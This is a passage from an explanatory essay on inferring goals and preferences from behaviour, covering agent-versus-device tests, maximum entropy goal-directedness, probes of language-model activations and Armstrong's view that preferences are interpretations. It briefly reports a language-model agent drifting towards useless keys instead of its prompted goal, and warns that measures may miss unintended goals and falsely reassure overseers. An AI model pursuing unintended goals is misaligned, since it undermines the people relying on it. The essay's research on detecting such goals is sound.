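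The location problem is worse. The scheme counts every finite set of cells, so there is no need to specify where a preference is. But this means separately counting a person's brain, the same brain without one cell, and the brain plus a little of the skull, all of which presumably have similar goals. The weight of that person's preferences would then depend partly on how many overlapping structures one can draw around them, which has nothing to do with what they want.

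### Device or agent?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the problem more tractable by assuming that we already know which system we are looking at and what its inputs and outputs are. They also include the hypothesis that the system has no goal. They call a system a *device* if we describe it directly by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal and assume that it acts more or less optimally to achieve it. Any system can be described either way, so they ask which description explains its behaviour better.

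A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, is an agent even when it picks its moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description would consist mostly of an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while the goal of winning at go takes a few words to state.

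To turn this into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues take all the device descriptions they want to consider, work out the probability that each gives to the observed outputs, and form a weighted average, M_d. They do the same for agents to get M_g. The agents in question choose a best action most of the time and make mistakes at some rate, and the calculation averages over all possible rates, so the observer needn't know how competent the system is. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

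P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a yellow triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it (one of six things) and the direction of its last move (one of four). That makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic devices. Described as an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each kind of explanation gives to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

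| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 per cent) |

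For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The long route to the blue balloon is inefficient, but the balloon is hard to reach, so a device would be unlikely to get there by accident. Neither explanation fits the random path, but the calculation still has to favour one of them because it includes no third option.

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for a different one. Treating the triangle as a device explains this path better (64.5) than treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal (92.1). But treating it as an agent that occasionally changes its goal explains the path much better than either (30.3). So whether the same path is better explained by a device or an agent depends on what the observer thinks agents are like.

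The verdict also depends on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls". They reply that it stops seeming like an agent once we see how simple the corresponding device is. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals included.

Considering every computable device and every computable goal, weighted by simplicity, does not solve this problem, because one possible device is a general-purpose planner with a goal plugged into it. Describing any agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, for the planner, and the distinction becomes much less interesting. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. Agents may then look too good, because the method ignores the time they spend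 planning, so Orseau and colleagues suggest a larger penalty for complicated goals, for instance by counting the length of the goal twice. These changes are sensible, but they show that whether a system is classed as a device or an agent can depend on the penalties the observer chooses.

A later theorem makes the prices even more important. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, allow an observer to attribute beliefs as well as goals, by describing an imaginary environment that the system takes itself to be in and an event that it is trying to bring about there. They prove that for any deterministic behaviour whatever, there is an environment and a goal for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. The simplest case is close to Shah's construction: the system "believes" that any deviation from what it does would destroy all hope of success. (Random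 behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because it mixes deterministic behaviours that would each do just as well.)

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues, since it means that no special feature of behaviour distinguishes agents from other systems. It doesn't refute *Agents and Devices*, which requires only that a goal be a simpler explanation than a mechanism, but it does mean that the distinction depends entirely on how simplicity is measured. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework doesn't yet provide a way to determine which attributions are better or more natural.

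Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a system's internal states and a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. They check whether the internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden part that update correctly with new information, and whether the system's actions are the best ones given those beliefs. This test does not compare predictions, and it requires more than outputs that look right. The observer still has to supply the decision problem, however, and more than one may fit.

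### Scoring a mouse

The methods above give the probability that a system has a particular goal, or any goal at all. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead propose a measure of how goal-directed a system is, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). Following Dennett, they say that a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it optimises that function.

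Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at the left or right end, with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. How goal-directed is it with respect to a utility function U that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it?

First we need to know what a mouse with this goal would do. A perfect one would always go to the cheese, but we don't want to say that only perfect mice have goals. So for every average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy here measures the randomness of the choices, and maximising it avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success.) For a single decision these policies all have the same form:

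probability of a move = exp(β × expected utility of the move) / the sum of the same expression over all moves.

The number β measures how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best move.

Next, we find the β that best predicts the actual mouse. The mouse's average utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Differentiating the accuracy of the prediction with respect to β gives the actual mouse's average utility minus the model mouse's, so the best β is the one at which they are equal. The model mouse must therefore also go to the cheese with probability 0.8:

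e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so e^2β = 4 and β = log 2.

Finally, we compare this model's predictions with those of somebody who has no idea what the mouse wants and gives each direction a probability of one half. The average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For the even guess it is log ½ = −0.69. The difference is the score:

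MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Longer tasks have higher maximums because they give more chances to show that success isn't luck.

A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because the formula allows β to be negative, and β = −log 2 predicts this mouse as well as β = log 2 predicted the first. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is also unlikely to be an accident. But the sign matters if we want to know what the mouse prefers. They note that we could give a negative score to any mouse that does worse than random, but leave this out for simplicity.

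A mouse that always turns right gets the cheese half the time, so its average utility is 0. The best β and the mouse's score are both 0, even though its behaviour is completely predictable. If we instead define utility by which end of the corridor the mouse reaches, the same mouse scores 0.69. This is reasonable, since it seems to care about going right and not about cheese, but it means that a score always depends on the chosen variables as well as the mouse.

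MEG has two properties that simpler measures lack. First, it doesn't depend on the units of utility, because it fits β. If we instead set β = 1 and measured how well the resulting model predicts a mouse that always takes the cheese, the average log-probability would be −0.13 if cheese is worth 1 and −0.018 if it is worth 2, so changing the units would make the mouse seem more goal-directed. Second, a system that can't affect whether it achieves a goal always scores 0 for that goal, as a rock does for the goal of making the sun rise.

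When we don't know the utility function, we can search a class of them and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a small gridworld, where an agent has to reach a goal while the wind blows it towards a cliff. As expected, the agent's score fell towards zero as they made more of its moves random. They also extended the goal from one square to four. The agent was optimal each time, but its score for the goal it was optimising fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. The highest score found by searching over utility functions stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest of the goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those nearest squares explained its behaviour better than the goal it had been given.

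MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the goal-directedness score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be pointless. The score also applies only to the situations tested. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first step takes them to different parts of the environment.

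### Looking inside the network

Behaviour is limited evidence, and with neural networks we can also look at the internals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, started from the idea that a goal-directed policy should be close to optimal for many reward functions, especially *sparse* ones, which reward only a few situations and so require planning ahead. They imagine producing a policy either by picking every action at random or by picking a reward function at random and then finding a good policy for it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it in the second way divided by the probability of getting it in the first.

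That ratio is hard to compute directly, but one can estimate it by producing equal numbers of policies in each way and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from a reward function, then by Bayes' rule the estimated ratio is p / (1 − p). A policy with p = 0.9 therefore scores 9.

In random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that came from reward functions tended to move around and keep more options open. In a simulated taxi game, classifiers could also separate policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. But when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the actions in each taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated the changed policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera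 concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often the taxi stayed still.

Xu and Rivera fine-tuned a language model, Meta's Llama-2-7B, on school mathematics problems. One version learned from every token (roughly, every word) of the solutions and another from one random token per text. They trained a classifier to tell the versions apart from their *activations*, the numbers inside a network as it processes a text. The classifier also worked reasonably well on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens between the other two. Training on a sparse signal therefore leaves a trace that a classifier can find, but it is less clear what the trace has to do with goals. A model that learns from one random token is still learning to predict text, and nobody has shown that it plans further ahead. Xu and Rivera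 acknowledge that they cannot independently check whether their classifiers measure goal-directedness.

More recent work looks for things that a goal-directed system would need, such as a map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate to a goal square on grids of various sizes. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that extract particular information from the model's activations, to reconstruct its picture of the grid. The probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, they placed the model and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions.

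This lets us distinguish a system that isn't pursuing the goal from one that misrepresents its own position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded grid, which suggests that many of its failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. But the real grid explained the model's moves better overall than the single best decoded grid did. And when Arghal and colleagues replaced activations to change the apparent position of the model or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they intervened at all layers at once. They haven't shown that the model uses the grid they decoded to choose its moves.

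Arghal and colleagues also put useless keys on some grids. The model picked one up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistakes on those grids were moves towards the key. They suspect it had learned from games that keys are worth having. They knew the intended goal because they had written it in the prompt, but the model's behaviour also showed an attraction to keys.

### Missing cheese and second mice

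In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no method of this kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to MEG and to probes are easier to answer than others.

Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a grid with no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random can't be distinguished from looking for it. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a mouse scores 0 if it can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but since all the behaviours score 0, nobody would wrongly conclude that the mouse wants cheese. The same applies to Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. If both moves have the same utility,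 the model predicts random movement for every β, and the score is 0.

The example does show the opposite mistake. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid surely wants cheese, but it scores 0 too. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since they regard the score as a measure of evidence and warn that lack of evidence doesn't show lack of a goal. The obvious remedy is to test the mouse on other grids, including some with cheese. A mouse that is too clumsy to reach the cheese raises a related problem. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do, and then how fully it uses those abilities for the task.

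Their next objection concerns how finely we describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it be satisfied with cream cheese, or with cheese tomorrow? More tests can separate some of these goals. For example, we could put cheddar at one end of a grid and cream cheese at the other to see which the mouse chooses. But after each test we can ask a finer question, and goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation we have tested will get the same score.

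MEG is even biased towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through the cheese, its score for cheese must be at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. They present this as an advantage, because it lets us detect long-term goals by looking at their short-term means. But it also means that relieving hunger can never get the higher score, even if that is why the mouse wants the cheese. Oesterheld's simplicity prior would at least choose between two goals that fit equally well, but the simpler goal may not be the right one, especially as even opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour.

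Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. The diagrams behind MEG represent a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about it, and the game-theoretic methods that drop this assumption quickly require too much computation. We can still measure one mouse by holding the other's policy fixed, which makes the other mouse part of the environment. But the resulting score is for one particular opponent, and may be a poor guide to what happens when both mice adapt. This objection therefore identifies a practical limit on what we can measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a lack of measurement isn't evidence that goals are absent.

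To test probes, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can achieve the same thing. This is limited evidence against Xu and Rivera, because their language-model experiment used activations, not weights, and sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a minimal sense. Arghal and colleagues did find usable information in activations.

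The conceptual version of the objection is stronger. A mouse might learn to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. A probe might then find "yellow" inside the mouse, and only the mouse's surroundings would make this a search for cheese. There may also be no goal inside to find. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task without representing any particular end point. A probe for "the goal" could fail on these mice even though their behaviour is plainly goal-directed.

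Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system, not what the system is like in itself. They would prefer to observe AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. They don't object to using the existing measures as tools, as long as people state the assumptions and stick to suitable settings.

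MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this. They already say that the score depends on the variables, and two researchers who agree on the variables and the class of utility functions will both get 0.19 for the same mouse. In that sense the score is as objective as Dennett claimed the success of the intentional stance to be. But the mathematics doesn't determine which variables to use. Researchers checking an AI system for unintended goals may not think to include the variables relevant to the goal it is pursuing, and the system will then get a low score that could falsely reassure them.

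## The view that preferences are an observer's interpretation

Every method of finding the goals that best explain a system's behaviour requires the observer to supply something first, such as a list of variables or a measure of simplicity. Armstrong thinks no better method could avoid this, because "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation that somebody adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He applies this to people as much as to thermostats.

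### Predicting people and helping them

Dennett's intentional stance is a tool for prediction. Armstrong's *preference stance* works in much the same way, by splitting a system into what it wants and how rationally it pursues it, but its purpose is to find out what people want so that somebody (perhaps an AI) can give it to them. A stance that is useful for one of these purposes may therefore be unsuitable for the other.

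Suppose the homeowner turns the dial to 26 whenever she comes in from the cold, and turns it down to 20 an hour later. Perhaps she wants 20 degrees all along and wrongly believes a higher setting warms the room faster. Or perhaps she wants the room to climb towards 26 for that hour, and is making no mistake. Both explanations predict every turn of the dial, so a gas company forecasting her bill can use either. An engineer programming a controller to serve her has to choose, because the controller should heat the room to 20 and hold it there if the first explanation is right, but let it climb towards 26 for an hour if the second is.

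Asking someone what she wants gives us more behaviour to interpret, and to rely on her answer we have to assume that she knows what she wants and reports it accurately. If we make an assumption about how rational she is, we can infer her preferences from her behaviour, and we can likewise infer her rationality by assuming her preferences. According to Armstrong, we can't infer both from behaviour alone, and a theorem he proved with Sören Mindermann shows that favouring simple explanations doesn't help.

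### Why people agree about each other

Most people would still pick the first explanation without much thought. Armstrong attributes this to empathy. We evolved to understand other people by modelling them as humans like ourselves, and we all do this in much the same way. When we assess ourselves this way, we get roughly the same results as others do when they assess us. So there is approximately something that humans want, and most humans can agree on it, at least in ordinary circumstances, which makes preferences feel like part of the world.

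One objection is that empathy improves our predictions. If you realise that a friend is hungry and too embarrassed to say so, you can predict what they will do when the sandwiches arrive, which suggests that you have discovered something about them. Armstrong replies that empathy helps you predict people because of how your brain works. We could have evolved one process for pursuing our own goals and a separate one for predicting other people, but using our own goals for both seems to have been easier. Attributing goals is therefore the easiest way for humans to predict people, but it might not be for other observers.

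He compares this to explaining thunder by saying that Thor is angry. This feels simpler than electromagnetism because we already know what anger is like. But defining "angry" from scratch would require describing something like a human mind, which would take far longer than writing down the laws of electromagnetism. Similarly, an observer without our empathy might find it simplest to assume that everyone is rational. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and social science and can predict and manipulate people perfectly. The AI still concludes that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

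Armstrong doesn't mention that, to predict people perfectly, an AI would also have to predict what they say about each other's wants. It would have to predict that most people would say the homeowner wants 20 degrees, which would require some working model of human empathy. This makes the ordinary human interpretation less hidden from such an AI than the example suggests. But the AI could predict how people interpret each other without acting on their interpretation, and Armstrong regards getting our empathy into an AI as part of the challenge.

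People anthropomorphise when they apply empathy to the weather, the stars or the stock market, and Armstrong suggests that this is how we came to invent weather gods. If our empathy were weaker, we would make fewer of these mistakes but more mistakes about people. He calls this second kind of error dehumanisation, which includes false beliefs about people as well as a lack of sympathy. For example, people often believe that the members of a rival group all act together, never disagree among themselves and are openly evil.

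Even if there are no facts about preferences, some of these interpretations are errors because they get other facts wrong. Whether the members of a rival group disagree with each other is an ordinary factual question, and a trader who thinks the market is vengeful will presumably lose money. But where two interpretations predict equally well, as with the homeowner, Armstrong can say only that one of them departs from how humans normally interpret each other.

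It is also unclear how much this interpretation depends on empathy. A prison guard who feels nothing for the inmates can still see that one of them is trying to escape. This suggests that people may learn the concept of wanting from examples, as they learn other everyday concepts.

Armstrong also concludes that aliens would interpret our motives in ways we would consider incorrect, and that we would do the same to them, no matter how much information either side had. Our empathy is a product of human evolution, so a species with a different history would probably have a different version of it. Dennett's Martians, who predicted people using only physics, missed the patterns in human behaviour altogether, whereas Armstrong's aliens might see the same patterns as we do but treat what we consider a mistake as a desire.

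This is plausible for the homeowner's dial. It is less plausible for someone running out of a burning building, since any evolved species would probably recognise an attempt to avoid injury. Armstrong could reply that this would only show that the two species had similar histories in that respect.

### The robot that shoots at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2011), illustrates how readily we attribute goals. The robot's entire program is to move forward, sweep its camera around, and fire a laser at any part of the image in which the blue component passes a threshold. An observer would probably conclude that it exists to rid the world of blue objects. The observer might guess that it is a surgical robot that kills cancer cells marked with blue dye, or that the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

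Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Every time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and shoots uselessly at the hologram. Next, somebody fits a lens that inverts the colours. The robot doesn't resist, and from then on it shoots at yellow things because they register as blue. Alexander says that redefining the robot's goal as minimising whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms, would be like overfitting a curve. He concludes that the robot isn't minimising anything. It carries out a program, and any goal belonged to the people who wrote it.

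He also imagines giving the robot a human-level intelligence that can learn about itself only by watching what it does. The intelligence might decide that it is on a holy quest against blue, then be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow after the lens change. This bears on Armstrong's view because it means a system's opinion of its own goals can also be an interpretation.

But Alexander's argument differs from Armstrong's because Alexander says that calling the robot a blue-minimiser is a mistake. His evidence is the robot's program, which never compares actions by how much blue they would leave in the world. If he is right, the interpretation contradicts a fact about the robot, and the same interpretation might be correct for a robot with a different program.

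In the comments, Wei Dai proposed a robot of this kind. It behaves exactly like Alexander's, but it models the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. Unlike Alexander's, it chooses its actions for their expected effect on blue. But the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so it is hard to say what the robot wants from it. One reader thought that the robot wants to avoid seeing blue, and that a clever enough version would use a mirror to burn out its own camera. Another thought that it wants to reduce the number of blue cells in the world according to its current model. Looking inside the robot therefore shows that it has some kind of goal, but not what the goal is about.

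A third reader saw no reason to worry about what the robot "actually" wants, because humans, unlike the robot, can be asked what they want, and can think about the question or defer to a wiser version of themselves. Someone else responded by describing a robot that answers such questions thoughtfully and then goes back to firing its laser at blue objects. An observer would have to decide whether to infer that robot's preferences from its answers or from its behavior.

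The robot's history can also affect the interpretation. Suppose engineers had trained it by rewarding it for destroying blue objects. Many people would then call it a badly designed blue-minimiser, even if the finished program were identical.

### An imaginary environment for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal and environment, which gives this view some formal support. Like Armstrong, they regard intentional descriptions as an optional perspective, and they wanted to express that idea mathematically. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to a lack of data.

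The observer then describes an imaginary environment, called a *teleo-environment*, which receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At every step it also produces either "success" or "nothing", a signal the system cannot see. The observer may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system if no other policy is more likely than the system's own to produce at least one success. The imaginary environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

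Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. In an environment where success never happens, every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal, even one that acts at random. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it has such an interpretation. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one. The teleo-environment then *specifies* the policy, and anyone who knew the goal and the beliefs could work out exactly what the system would do.

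The proof is in a companion paper. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, build an environment that tests whether a system sticks to a given deterministic policy. We can apply it to a simplified version of Alexander's robot that has only two sensor readings, blue and not blue:

- At each step the environment chooses the reading by tossing a fair coin, and signals success with probability 3/4.
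- If the robot ever departs from its program, there are no more successes after that step.

The real robot never departs from its program. The probability that it has had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Suppose a second robot is identical except that it doesn't fire if the very first reading is blue, which happens with probability 1/2. In that case, the probability of no success is 1/4 at the first step and 1/4 again at the second, when the robot doesn't fire. After that it cannot succeed. It therefore fails with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32, so the real robot does better. The real robot also does better than one following any other policy, so this environment specifies the real robot's policy.

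Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, so only deterministic systems have a teleo-environment that specifies them, unless we compare a system only with others that share its limitations. For example, suppose a driver must leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether there has already been one. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Among drivers with no memory, the goal of leaving at the second exit therefore uniquely specifies a random policy. So whether a goal fully accounts for random behaviour depends on what the observer assumes the system could have done instead.

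The framework also shows how two observers can disagree about a system's beliefs yet always make the same predictions. Suppose that at the first step a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and entering room X, where pressing button A would bring another success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where it needs to press button B to succeed. It can't tell which room it is in. Since only one success counts, the best policy is to press B. One observer might say that the system is sure it is in room Y. Another might say that it thinks it is probably in room X, but presses B because its choice matters only if it is in room Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal system can always be described in both ways, and that both descriptions remain consistent as it receives new information. In the first description, the system updates its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded, whether or not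 it has. In the second, it updates only on its own readings and actions.

This ambiguity goes far beyond the free choice of scale and origin in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The same system can have very different teleo-environments, partly because the framework specifies neither the goal nor the environment. In inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour), by contrast, researchers usually know the environment and have to find only the goal.

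None of this proves Armstrong right, because the theorems concern behaviour, and McGregor and colleagues are officially agnostic about whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. They admit that their framework can't distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, though a person might reason slowly with one and quickly with the other. They suspect that limits on computation will eventually help to separate natural interpretations from silly ones. A realist about preferences can accept every theorem and still say that the facts about preferences depend on how a system processes information.

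### The four choices that make an agent

Abel and colleagues make the broader argument that any judgement about whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*. They start from a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and others, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer has to make a choice to decide whether a system meets each of these conditions.

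The boundary between an agent and its environment is often a matter of convenience. When a person feels their way with a stick, the agent might or might not include the stick. When a learning program uses a neural network, the agent might include the whole network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of the environment. Moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal.

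We need a causal model to decide whether a system is the source of its actions. We would normally say that a wrecking ball and its operator are the source when the ball knocks down a wall, and that a bird is the source when it flaps its wings. But Abel and colleagues cite work on discovering agents in causal models which found that the answer depends on the variables in the model. Two reasonable choices of variables can lead to different conclusions about whether there is an agent.

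They make the same argument about goals as about the rock and the broken thermostat, and they find the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every behaviour earns the same reward. Researchers therefore add a principle, such as simplicity, to rule out uninteresting goals.

Adaptation raises a similar problem, because whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A working thermostat seems to adapt if we count its responses to temperature, but not if we count only changes to the rule it applies, which stays the same all winter.

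Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent, though they acknowledge that they haven't defined reference frames mathematically or proved the claim formally. Their argument shows that an observer has to make these choices, but it is less convincing as support for their claim that the choices are arbitrary. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables lead to different answers in some cases. Every plausible set could still lead to the same answer in many other cases, and some sets could be better than others. They leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive usefulness, Dennett's criterion, as one possibility.

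### Relative, but not a matter of opinion

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective once we fix the frame. If a passenger walks towards the back of a train at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train, and the train is travelling at 100, the passenger is moving at 95 relative to the track. Similarly, two people who correctly apply the test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* to the same machine and the same decision problem will get the same answer.

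The comparison with speed is imperfect, however, because physicists have a rule for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, so that both figures describe the same situation, and nobody has such a rule for agency. An objective answer can also be uninteresting. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine with no outputs can pass the part of their test about beliefs, under an interpretation in which it influences its surroundings, though these "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

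Dennett takes a middle position between realism and interpretationism about belief. For a realist, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether they have caught a virus, while for an interpretationist it is more like asking whether they have style or talent. But Dennett doesn't think that every answer to the second kind of question is equally good, and in *The intentional stance* he calls the patterns that his Martians miss "perfectly objective".

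Armstrong can accept these patterns. Both explanations of the homeowner's behaviour describe the same pattern, in which she turns the dial up when she comes in and down an hour later. They differ on which part of the pattern is a desire and which part is an error, and predicting her behaviour correctly doesn't settle that. Armstrong can also accept that there is an answer once we adopt the normal human frame, since he thinks most people's interpretations of each other roughly agree. The remaining dispute is whether anything other than our own purposes makes that frame correct. People who want help from a machine may only need it to interpret them using the frame they already use themselves.

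### Looking for a test without an observer

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, arguing that it makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system. They also distrust tests based on behaviour, since a system can have a capacity it never gets to show, just as the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards.

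One proposed necessary condition depends on how a system processes information, where a rule T transforms an input I into a response R. The examples in the table include a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to it earlier.

| Class | How it responds | Simulated example | Result with a repeating input |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | R is I multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on I, plus noise | A switch with two fixed settings | Instant response, no memory |
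| II | R = T(I) plus noise, where T is fixed and may involve memory | A memristor | The same delayed response in every cycle |
| III | As in Class II, but each response can change T | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity | A response that drifts from cycle to cycle |

According to Kagan and colleagues, a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but not every Class III system is one. The simulations distinguished the three devices. For example, when the researchers gradually increased the input frequency, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant level, while the self-adjusting memristor's sensitivity rose.

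This probably does not remove the observer. The self-adjusting memristor also follows fixed equations. If we treat its sensitivity as part of its internal state, as Kagan and colleagues treat the ordinary memristor's resistance, its rule never changes and it belongs in Class II. They put recurrent neural networks in Class III, but a trained network whose weights no longer change also has a fixed rule and a changing state. Classifying these systems requires the same choice about what counts as adaptation that Abel and colleagues described.

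The thermostat is also hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat also just switches the heating fully on or off. In their simulation, the Class I "thermostat" follows a fixed schedule regardless of its input. McCarthy's thermostat leaves the heat as it is when the room is at 20 degrees, so its response depends on what happened earlier. It has a memory if we count the on/off state as part of the thermostat, but not if we count that state as an input from the boiler. The condition may still be useful to researchers who agree on how to describe a system. However, it doesn't specify *which* preferences an agent has, so it doesn't affect Armstrong's main claim.

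In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) want a theory of what causes an agent to act. They object that a successful prediction from the intentional stance doesn't reveal a causal mechanism, and that interpretations vary with how much the observer requires of an agent. Some observers might call a system an agent if it pursues a goal, while others might require it to switch between goals, generate its own, or be the real origin of its actions.

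Ohmura and colleagues propose instead a system that follows laws at two levels. The lower level is physical, like the activity of neurons. The higher level consists of summaries of the lower one and a sequence that determines how the summaries combine into a target. Feedback then adjusts the physical state until it meets the target. A summary can't change unless something physical changes, but they argue that the sequence can follow its own laws, so the target changes first and the physical state follows. A thermostat wouldn't be such a system, because somebody else chose its target.

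This would give beliefs and desires a definite causal role, which an interpretation doesn't have. So far it is a proposal, without evidence that brains or computers work that way. It also isn't obvious how the sequence can be independent of the physical level if a physical device has to store it. Even in a system built to this design, a target might not be what the system wants. If the homeowner's brain contained a target of 26 degrees for the first hour, we would know what caused her to turn the dial, but we would still have to decide whether the target was a desire or part of her mistake about how heating works.

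## The view that preferences are real but imprecise features of a mind

People who hold the fourth view think preferences are real but imprecise, just as mountains exist even though nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to become one. They accept that no formula will extract the homeowner's preferences from her behaviour, but they don't conclude that her preferences exist only in someone's interpretation of her.

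### Learning what wanting is from examples

Armstrong presented his account of empathy again in a 2020 post, *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*. Steve Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI alignment and studies the brain's algorithms, replied in the comments under the username steve2152. He agreed that people simulate each other empathetically, but denied that anyone needs a special faculty to learn what wanting is.

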